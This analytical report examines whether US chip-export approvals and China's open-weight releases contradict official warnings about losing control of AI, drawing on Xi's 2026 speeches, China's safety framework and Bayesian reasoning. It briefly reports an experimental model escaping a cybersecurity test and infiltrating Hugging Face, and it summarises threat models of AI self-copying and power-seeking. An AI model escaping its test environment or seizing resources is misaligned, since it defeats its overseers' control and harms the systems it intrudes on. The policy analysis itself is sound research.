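# What Chinese and American policy on AI chips, computing power and open weights shows about official fear of losing control of AI

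## The question and how behavior can count as evidence

Leaders in Beijing and, less consistently, in Washington say that people must keep control of advanced artificial intelligence, but both governments also support policies that spread the technology or make it more powerful. On July 17, 2026, for example, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for constant work on measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI in his keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he also encouraged open source (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). Ten days later the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download and modify (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026).

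US policy shows a similar contrast. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026), and in September they agreed on a formal dialogue and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Yet from December 2025 through May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee figure reported by Reuters (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

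Neither contrast is enough to prove that officials don't mean what they say. That conclusion also depends on whether these policies make a loss of control more likely, what else could explain them, and how much a single act can reveal about the beliefs of the people behind it.

### The basic terms, and how each policy bears on the risk

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It comes in degrees. At the mild end, a system exceeds the limits its developers set, and they notice and stop it. At the severe end, a highly capable system pursues aims that nobody gave it, copies itself to computers its developers cannot reach, and resists attempts to switch it off. An event nearer the mild end occurred in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers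 share models (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

Chinese officials use the phrase more broadly. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that "control" in Xi's speech has meanings beyond an AI system going rogue. It would certainly include the disasters that AI safety researchers fear, but it can also cover social and political control.

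*Open weights* are the published parameters of a trained model, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change it, though the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, by Webster's account. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can't withdraw those copies or add safeguards to them, as it could if it had kept the weights private and served the model over the internet.

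Open release could raise the risk of losing control mainly because no single party can then correct a faulty model or shut it down everywhere. It could also lower the risk, because outsiders can study an open model closely and find problems that its developer missed. Defenders can also use open models. Hall reported that when Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI model's intrusion, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

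*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Training a model takes a great deal of compute at once, and serving it to users takes more for as long as they keep using it. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. More compute generally allows developers to train more capable models and run more copies of them at once, so expanding it can make a loss of control possible sooner. But the same chips can also run safety tests and systems that monitor other AI systems. Whether expansion increases or reduces the danger depends partly on what share goes to each use, which governments rarely disclose.

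An *export license* is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licenses for AI chips after reviewing each application with other agencies. Nvidia's H200 is a powerful chip, though not the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and its equivalents to China from a "presumption of denial", under which the expected answer is no, to case-by-case review, which has no default answer. The rule's conditions concern American supply, the buyer's security procedures and independent testing of the chips. Its summary includes no condition on how a buyer will test or contain the models it trains.

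An export approval is better evidence of what American officials were willing to permit than of how much Chinese computing capacity grew, because approved chips may not be delivered. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July 2026, when hundreds of thousands of chips had already been approved, the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal".

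Chip sales could raise or lower the risk. They let Chinese developers train stronger models sooner, which gives American developers a closer competitor and a reason to hurry. But a Chinese industry that relies on American chips leaves Washington with some leverage and some knowledge of who is using them. More chips might also weaken one motive for releasing open weights. Webster lists limited access to semiconductors among the reasons Chinese startups publish their models, since a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model.

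### Loss of control is not misuse

*Misuse* occurs when a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies, for example by breaking into a bank's computers or helping to design a pathogen. It differs from loss of control, as defined above, because someone still controls the system, even though it is the wrong person.

The difference between misuse and loss of control matters here because much of the available evidence is about misuse. In May 2026 US and Chinese officials discussed a protocol to keep non-state "bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). A government could strongly want that protocol even if it thought runaway AI was science fiction. Similarly, most of the dangers that Webster considers as possible triggers for a Chinese clampdown on open weights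 involve people using a model to organize dissent, mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. If Beijing did clamp down after a cyberattack, we would learn much more about its tolerance for cyberattacks than about its fear of losing control of AI.

Misuse can cause loss of control, for example if someone strips the safeguards from an open model and deliberately sets it loose. Some precautions also guard against both. Testing a model before release can reveal hacking ability as well as a tendency to evade oversight, and an incident hotline could be used to report either kind of problem. For such measures, the reasons officials give and the specific tests they require are more informative than the fact that the measures exist.

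### Four things a gap might mean

If officials warn about losing control of AI and then adopt a policy that raises that risk, there are at least four possible explanations, and only one of them implies that the warnings were insincere.

Officials may not believe in the risk at all. In that case, their speeches about it serve some other purpose, such as building a reputation for responsibility or gaining a larger part in writing international rules. The telling sign would be a government's refusal to fund even inexpensive precautions, such as a small testing program that would slow nobody down.

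Officials may believe that losing control of AI is a real risk but think it is small or some years away. Chinese experts have told Webster that if extraordinary dangers appear, American developers will probably encounter them first, because the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind. If so, it can make sense to publish today's model and keep the option of blocking a later one. We would expect officials who think this way to watch for warning signs, prepare to act on them, and change their behavior as the danger gets closer.

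Officials may take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still put something else ahead of it. In June 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November he expected the two countries to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A person can consistently hold both positions. One would expect such a person to take far more precautions when they barely weaken the country's competitive position than when they weaken it a lot.

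Finally, officials may believe in the risk but be unable to act on it. An agency may lack legal authority, or the people who give the speeches may not be the people who make the decisions. This explanation fits some policies better than others. Webster is confident that China's government could stop its companies from releasing weights, and concludes that officials did not regard the releases so far as an unacceptable risk. The day after Xi spoke, Beijing's city government publicized Kimi K3 on its website, in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The explanation fits chip licenses even less well, since the American government issues them itself. But a government with full power over its own companies may have none over its rival's, and so may judge that holding back would set it back a great deal and make the world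 hardly any safer.

A release alone can't support a conclusion much stronger than Webster's. "Not an unacceptable risk" could mean that officials saw no risk, a distant risk, or a serious risk they chose to accept.

### When an act is evidence of a belief

An act is evidence about whether officials fear losing control of AI only if that fear would make the act more or less likely. If officials would have done the same thing with or without the fear, the act should not change anyone's mind about whether they have it, however reckless it looks.

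Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Call officials "sincere" if they believe that loss of control is a real risk, whatever size or date they put on it. Then:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (probability of the act if sincere ÷ probability of the act if insincere)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a government is sincere, and that it would allow a risky release with probability 0.6 if it is sincere and 0.9 if it is not. After the release, the chance of sincerity is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, so the release is weak evidence against sincerity.

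Suppose instead that the government holds the release back. The remaining probabilities are 0.4 for a sincere government and 0.1 for an insincere one, so the chance of sincerity rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Permissive decisions reveal little because either kind of government would usually make them, whereas restraint is unusual, and much more so for a government with no concern. With these numbers, it would take four separate permissive decisions to outweigh one act of restraint.

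But restraint is strong evidence of fear only if it is hard to explain in other ways. In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened the rules on remote access to advanced American chips, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The aim was to limit China's ability to train its best models. An American government with no fear of losing control would have had the same reason to adopt the rules, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds that the government fears losing control barely change. Most speeches are weak evidence for the same reason. If a sincere leader would warn about AI with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.9, a warning raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to only 51%.

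"Sincere" also covers very different officials. The next table splits the sincere half into four equal groups. Three are the groups described in the previous section. Members of the fourth think the danger is urgent, put it first and have the power to act. The probabilities are again invented, and they still average 0.6.

| What is true of officials | Chance before | Probability that they allow the release, or that it goes ahead anyway | Chance after |
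|---|---|---|---|
| They do not believe in the risk | 50% | 0.9 | 60% |
| They think it small or distant | 12.5% | 0.8 | 13.3% |
| They believe in it but put other aims first | 12.5% | 0.6 | 10% |
| They believe in it but cannot act | 12.5% | 0.9 | 15% |
| They think it urgent, put it first and can act | 12.5% | 0.1 | 1.7% |

The release nearly rules out the last group but does little to distinguish among the others. So permissive behavior can be strong evidence against one demanding kind of concern but weak evidence against concern in general. Arguments about hypocrisy often treat strong evidence against that one kind as strong evidence against any concern.

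Five independent permissive decisions, each with the two-to-three ratio, would lower the chance of sincerity from 50% to about 12%. But if all five follow from a single standing policy, they are closer to one decision than to five. For the same reason, the 879,000 approved chips are not 879,000 pieces of evidence, and a Chinese policy of tolerating open weights does not provide new evidence each time a company uses it.

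The 0.6 is the most contestable number here. Someone who thinks a sincere government would almost never allow such a release might put it at 0.1, and the release would then lower the chance that the government is sincere from 50% to 10%. Two people can agree on every fact about Kimi K3 or the H200 and still disagree this widely because they have different ideas of what a frightened government would do.

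## What Beijing and Washington have said about losing control of AI

Chinese leaders have told other governments since 2023 that AI must stay under human control. In October of that year, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles in which Beijing called on developers to maintain that control at all times and to build systems that people can monitor and trace.

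Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Colville of the China Media Project that before ChatGPT's rise, only the Ministry of Science and Technology within the Chinese government referred to safety issues, including the loss of human control. Sheehan said AI regulation was about managing public opinion until mid-2023. Much of that work fell to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

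### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC later oversaw the AI Safety Governance Framework, a much more detailed account of how people might lose control of AI. The first version came out in September 2024. Its official English introduction, which appears in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), gives the purpose as implementing Xi's Initiative. The risks in the first version already included an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

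Version 2.0 of the framework followed on September 15, 2025. According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, China's national computer emergency response center organized research institutes, specialist AI bodies and companies to write it under the CAC's guidance. It is formally a technical document of TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's AI standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. They also noted that the framework is not binding, so it ranks well below a law. It can still lead to firmer rules. Ten days later, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

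The framework's passage on loss of control is close to the severe end of the range described earlier. It says AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and then seek power, with the risk of "competing with humanity for control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, gives the passage in Chinese and English. The Chinese is slightly more guarded, using "do not rule out" for the leap in intelligence where the English uses "may".

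As countermeasures, the document proposes that people keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also says developers should regularly test whether a model might escape control. The English version says developers "will be required" to run those tests, but the Chinese sentence has no word for "required", and the document is non-binding, so it could not impose the duty anyway.

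Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters worried that a defect in an open model would spread to everything other people built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The second worry is about misuse, while a spreading defect could contribute to a loss of control but could just as well be an ordinary security hole. The only technical remedy they proposed was more assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. So by September 2025 Chinese officials had put in writing that open release carries dangers, but these were mostly different from the runaway system they described elsewhere in the document.

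If the drafters wrote mainly for foreigners, the warnings might be there to make China look responsible. Sheehan and Singer found some support for that view, since the framework has an official English translation and calls in places for international cooperation. But the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI through national economies. The first version had also led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the audience was primarily domestic.

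The framework is better evidence of concern than a summit speech, because a warning to Chinese standards committees does little for China's image abroad. But it is mainly evidence of what the experts and regulators who wrote it believed. To know whether the top leadership shared their view, we need Xi's own words.

### Xi's speeches in 2026

Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 was his first in-person appearance at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that his most substantive earlier remarks on AI came in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. In Shanghai he addressed foreign dignitaries as well as his own officials and companies, and the government published the full text.

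Xi organized the speech around four "observations". He said countries should be open and innovate, keep AI secure and controllable, respect the diversity of civilizations, and build global rules with a central role for the United Nations and more help for poorer countries. He encouraged open source in the passage on openness, which is mostly about economic growth. In the passage on security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, both to prevent malicious use and to keep AI "always under human control".

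Xi then asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no one, but the complaint fits American export controls on semiconductors, which Beijing has long criticized. It also limits what he was endorsing, because a government can set up monitoring and emergency response at home without accepting that a rival may withhold chips from it in the name of safety.

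The call to "forestall loss of control" came near the end. According to Arcesati, this was the first time Xi is known to have used the phrase specifically about AI. In January he had raised the danger at a Politburo study session, but he was talking about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina forum, saw a "subtle but meaningful" change of posture. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly among other topics. Lu connected the new emphasis with Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. Stronger models could make the danger seem nearer, or give China more to gain from looking responsible. Lu left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic.

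Xi told the audience that China wanted the "fine steed" of AI to gallop "with both speed and stability", which fits the party's doctrine of pursuing development and security together. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took the speech to mean that Beijing wasn't ready to give up open source, whatever its safety concerns. But she also expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Some of Xi's remarks therefore support the release of Kimi K3, which complicates any argument that the release contradicts his speech.

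Xi called for human control of AI again on September 24, this time beside President Donald Trump at the White House. In his public remarks at the arrival ceremony, he said both countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", but he did not repeat the phrase "loss of control". In the talks that followed, he again asked for human control and for joint work against misuse, according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other".

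### What "control" and "safety" mean in Chinese

English readers can easily overestimate or underestimate how much these texts agree, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, this double meaning makes it hard to distinguish the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate from a much wider set of problems, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content.

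Early in his July speech, for example, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an unofficial translation from the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". Both are correct, but an American may think of spies and hackers when reading "security" and of a malfunctioning system when reading "safety".

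"Control" is harder still, because it can be unclear who is supposed to control what. Arcesati notes that *kekong*, "controllable", has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan and Singer used the political sense when they described the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

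Fear of losing control of AI can mean fear that nobody will be able to direct or shut down an AI system, or fear that the Communist Party will lose control of what AI systems say. The two overlap a great deal, because the party couldn't control a system that nobody could control, and so has an obvious reason to worry about one. But if a model obeys a user who asks it to explain a banned political subject, the party has lost control of the model's output while the user still controls the model. A rule against such answers would tell us almost nothing about whether Beijing fears runaway AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far.

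The term Xi used in July, *shikong*, or "loss of control", is more specific than "controllable" but still imprecise. Li Qiang, a law professor who wrote the entry in the CISS glossary, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese. Li proposed that it means either that a system fails to operate according to the goals people intended or that people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. That is close to the meaning used in this report. Framework 2.0, however, also applies the word to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that reaches terrorists through AI, which is a case of misuse.

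Chinese officials and experts have also stretched the idea of losing control to cover other concerns. The commerce and science ministries cited the risk that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly when they proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In a notice about exports, "escape control" may well mean that valuable know-how leaks abroad. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary for the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A day before Xi's July speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal treated preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI as part of human control, according to Arcesati.

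RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) describes a September article in which China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. He singled out American models with advanced hacking abilities. The danger he described was China's rivals using AI that they control, rather than people losing control of AI.

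Even so, the framework's warning about an AI that copies itself and competes with humanity for power can hardly refer to censorship or trade secrets. Xi's own sentence is less clear. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but doubts that Xi's speech shows a concern with *alignment*, the problem of making a system's aims match what people want. The Chinese text of his White House remarks, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), doesn't settle the question. Where the official English has "manage AI", Xi used *guankong*, which combines managing with controlling, and then said that AI's development should always be "controlled by people", without saying which people.

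### What American officials have said

Under President Joe Biden, the United States and China jointly affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement that took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The Trump administration has produced no comparable official text on AI in general. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

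The administration's main strategy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. It comes closest to addressing loss of control when it recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead work on understanding how AI models reach their outputs, controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. The stated reason is that developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. That reasoning doesn't depend on a belief that an AI system might ever escape its makers' control. The plan also encourages open-weight models, as Xi's speech does.

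American officials said much more in the autumn of 2026. They were responding to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to a September 12 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, expressed similar views. On September 14 Trump replied in posts on his social media network, Truth Social. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

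These posts come as close as anything from either government to an outright denial of the risk. Trump was addressing the American public seven weeks before congressional elections in which data centers were a major issue, and he presented the warnings as part of a conspiracy that pleased only China. But in the same posts he claimed a good deal of control over AI companies, boasting that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

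Trump's later remarks were less absolute. On the day of Xi's White House visit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. But he agreed with Xi to set up an alert channel for AI incidents, and in October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

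The two November remarks can be reconciled, since a president can favor voluntary testing and a hotline while opposing binding rules. Either remark is much harder to reconcile with the September 14 posts, unless Trump's "bad elements" are hackers and terrorists and he still considers runaway AI a fantasy. Nothing in these remarks rules out that reading.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came nearest to Xi's language. He spoke in New York on November 10 at the gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, eight days before the start of a summit in Shenzhen where Trump was due to meet Xi. Bessent expected Washington and Beijing to share practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" and ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. The remarks were more than a personal opinion, since Bessent read from a prepared text that the Treasury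 published and said that Trump had directed the dialogue. Trump had called runaway AI a hoax, but he was in effect sending officials to discuss how people could stay in charge of it.

Bessent called the subject of the dialogue "superintelligence", a word that usually means AI far more capable than any person. His use of it is weak evidence of concern about such systems, because the Trump administration routinely uses the word for AI in general. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), China's state news agency used "artificial intelligence" instead, reporting that Bessent described a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The report does not include the phrase about human judgment.

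Bessent's emphasis had also changed quickly. In September Bessent had gone beyond June's "biggest risk" remark and warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Taken literally, that would mean loss of control doesn't matter by comparison. In November Bessent still told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, but the speech now also included a risk that both share.

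### Two differently shaped gaps

China's official line on human control has been consistent from the 2023 Initiative through both versions of the framework to Xi's two speeches, and no Chinese official quoted here contradicts it. Readers can therefore compare China's behavior with this line, although "human control" alone is too vague to be much of a test. The framework is more useful because it lists particular measures. They can check whether Chinese developers test their models for signs that they might escape control, and whether anyone has built the circuit breakers. Releasing a powerful model freely is a less clear-cut violation than skipping these measures, since support for open source is part of the same official line.

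The United States has no such line, and the size of any gap between American statements and policy depends on which official is quoted. Chip sales and rapid data-center construction are consistent with Trump's September posts, because a government that thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to hold back because of it. These policies are much harder to reconcile with Bessent's promise to keep human judgment in command. But the chip approvals described earlier came months before that promise, so they can't show that Washington broke it. A charge of American hypocrisy would require an official who voiced the fear and then helped make a decision that ignored it.

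## The view that behavior refutes the words

The most skeptical reading of the gap between words and policy is that officials warn about losing control of AI because the warnings are useful to them, and that their policies show they don't believe what they say. Critics who make this argument about Beijing usually call its safety talk a bid for technology or influence, while those who make it about Washington point to its chip sales.

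### The case against Beijing

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government sees safety dialogues as "an opportunity to increase its access to technology". His main evidence was the one official AI dialogue the two countries held under Biden, in 2024. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. This is one side's version, and McGuire advocates much tighter controls. But a government's choice of delegates is also behavior, and diplomats alone can't get far in discussing how to test a model for signs that it evades oversight.

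Beijing had a plausible motive for voicing concern about AI risks. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) pointed out that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing those risks would answer many of the reasons given for the export controls. If speeches could make that commitment credible, they would be a very easy way to get chips.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, gives a reason to doubt that Beijing wants the chips so badly. Chinese authorities don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time. They would rather support Huawei and other domestic suppliers and accept weaker chips for a while. This weakens McGuire's argument but doesn't refute it, because Beijing may want other technology. In August 2025, Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* cited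 reports that China was pressing Washington to lift controls on the advanced memory chips that go into AI chips. Access to those memory chips would help China become self-sufficient.

In an argument about influence, written for the China Media Project in late 2025, Alex Colville advised readers to "expect China first, not safety first". An expert commentary published with Framework 2.0 said the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's audience was primarily domestic. They may be right, but the commentary shows that somebody was also thinking about foreign customers.

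In an earlier article for the China Media Project, Colville described standards that took effect in November 2025 and that a model must meet before a company can legally launch it in China. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." So Chinese regulators can impose detailed and continual testing when they care about the result. No comparable requirement enforces the framework's call for tests of whether a model might escape control. This contrast may be the skeptics' best evidence, because cost alone can't easily explain it.

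Beijing also passed up an easy chance to show concern in September 2026, when Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. A government afraid of runaway AI could have welcomed the idea in principle without committing itself to anything. It might even have gained from an American slowdown, since China trails the United States and could have caught up more easily. But Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", which suggests that Beijing suspected a plan to hold China back. A government with that suspicion might have rejected the proposal even if it feared runaway AI.

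### The case against Washington

American critics make the simpler complaint that selling AI chips to China contradicts the administration's stated goals. Raw Story's *'Square that circle'* (2026) reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, told CNN in September 2026 that he didn't understand how anyone could want America to win the AI race and also "sell China the ingredients". Transformer had made a similar point a year earlier, when Trump licensed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip than the H200, in return for 15% of the revenue. The administration's AI Action Plan had described denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security. Transformer inferred from the policy that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, "clearly does not believe" that transformative AI will arrive soon.

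Some defenders of the sales accept the same link between chips and beliefs. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) took up an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that the right chip policy depends largely on whether superintelligence is near. It argued that AI progress had plateaued and that selling H200s was therefore reasonable. Later progress has made that judgment outdated, but someone who expected a plateau could have supported the sales in good faith.

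However, the warnings that these critics accuse Washington of ignoring are about China pulling ahead. An official could fear Chinese competition without fearing runaway AI, or the reverse, so the approval of nearly 900,000 chips is only indirect evidence of whether officials fear losing control. Trump has openly called that danger a hoax, so the skeptics have more to prove about Beijing than about Washington.

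### From cheap talk to costly signals

Skeptics set aside what officials say and look for acts that an insincere government would avoid. If they find none, they infer officials' beliefs from their choices.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so an insincere speaker would make it too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models cheap talk between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver must decide what to do without being able to check it. In the model, the message can carry some information, but it carries less as the two sides' interests move apart.

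Suppose, for example, that Beijing's true concern about losing control of AI lies between 0 and 1, and that a foreign government considers every level equally likely. The foreign government wants its level of trust to match Beijing's level of concern, but Beijing wants 0.1 more trust than that. Beijing can't credibly report an exact level, because the foreign government would expect it to exaggerate. In the model's standard version, the most Beijing can convey is whether its concern is above or below 0.3. The foreign government responds to "below" with trust of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If Beijing's concern is exactly 0.3, it wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If its concern is lower, it does better by saying "below", and if higher, by saying "above". If Beijing wants at least 0.25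 more trust than its concern warrants, no message conveys any information.

Skeptics think Beijing would like foreigners to trust it however worried it is about losing control of AI. If they are right, the two sides' interests are too far apart for foreigners to learn from Xi's speeches whether he is afraid.

The second step concerns *costly signals*. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending resources up front, as when it mobilizes troops, or tie its own hands with a commitment that would be painful to break later. With AI, a government could sink costs by devoting scarce chips to safety tests. It could tie its hands by announcing a level of danger above which no company may publish a model's weights, if there were people able to punish it for backing down. Such punishment is harder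 to arrange where the government controls the press.

Whether a precaution reveals fear depends on how much a government gives up by taking it. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to any government, and safer AI is worth another 4 to one that fears losing control. If the precaution means giving up 7, only the fearful government gains by taking it, so observers can tell the two kinds apart. If it means giving up 3, both will take it, and observers learn nothing about which one is afraid.

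The third step is *revealed preference*, the inference from choices to priorities. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers through what they buy instead of what they say they want. A shopper who buys apples when pears are just as affordable prefers apples. Political writers often reason the same way. Thompson, in *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, pointed to the White House's exemption of AI hardware from its tariffs as evidence of what the administration "truly believes" about economics. Skeptics apply the same reasoning to Beijing and safety. They argue that Beijing must not be very afraid, because it promotes open weights when it could restrict them and only recommends tests for loss of control when it could require them.

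### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a good test of this reasoning because it is the largest institution Beijing has built around its message on AI governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech there, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In its summary, the ministry says the organization will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and doesn't mention human control.

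According to India's World, WAICO has a council, a secretariat and a mandate that covers technical standards, open-source ecosystems, training and other help for poorer countries, and coordination with the UN. All 29 founders belong to the Global South (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). A month later, WAICO had 38 members (ChinaTechNews.com, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China's legislature has since ratified the agreement. At a November briefing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the work would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

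Beijing stands to gain a good deal from this, both diplomatically and commercially. In Ng and Chan (2026), *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that China hopes wide adoption of its models will create overseas markets for its technology.

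China may also gain influence over the rules. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up to offer developing countries finance before anyone else proposed an alternative. WAICO's main offer is access to models. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".

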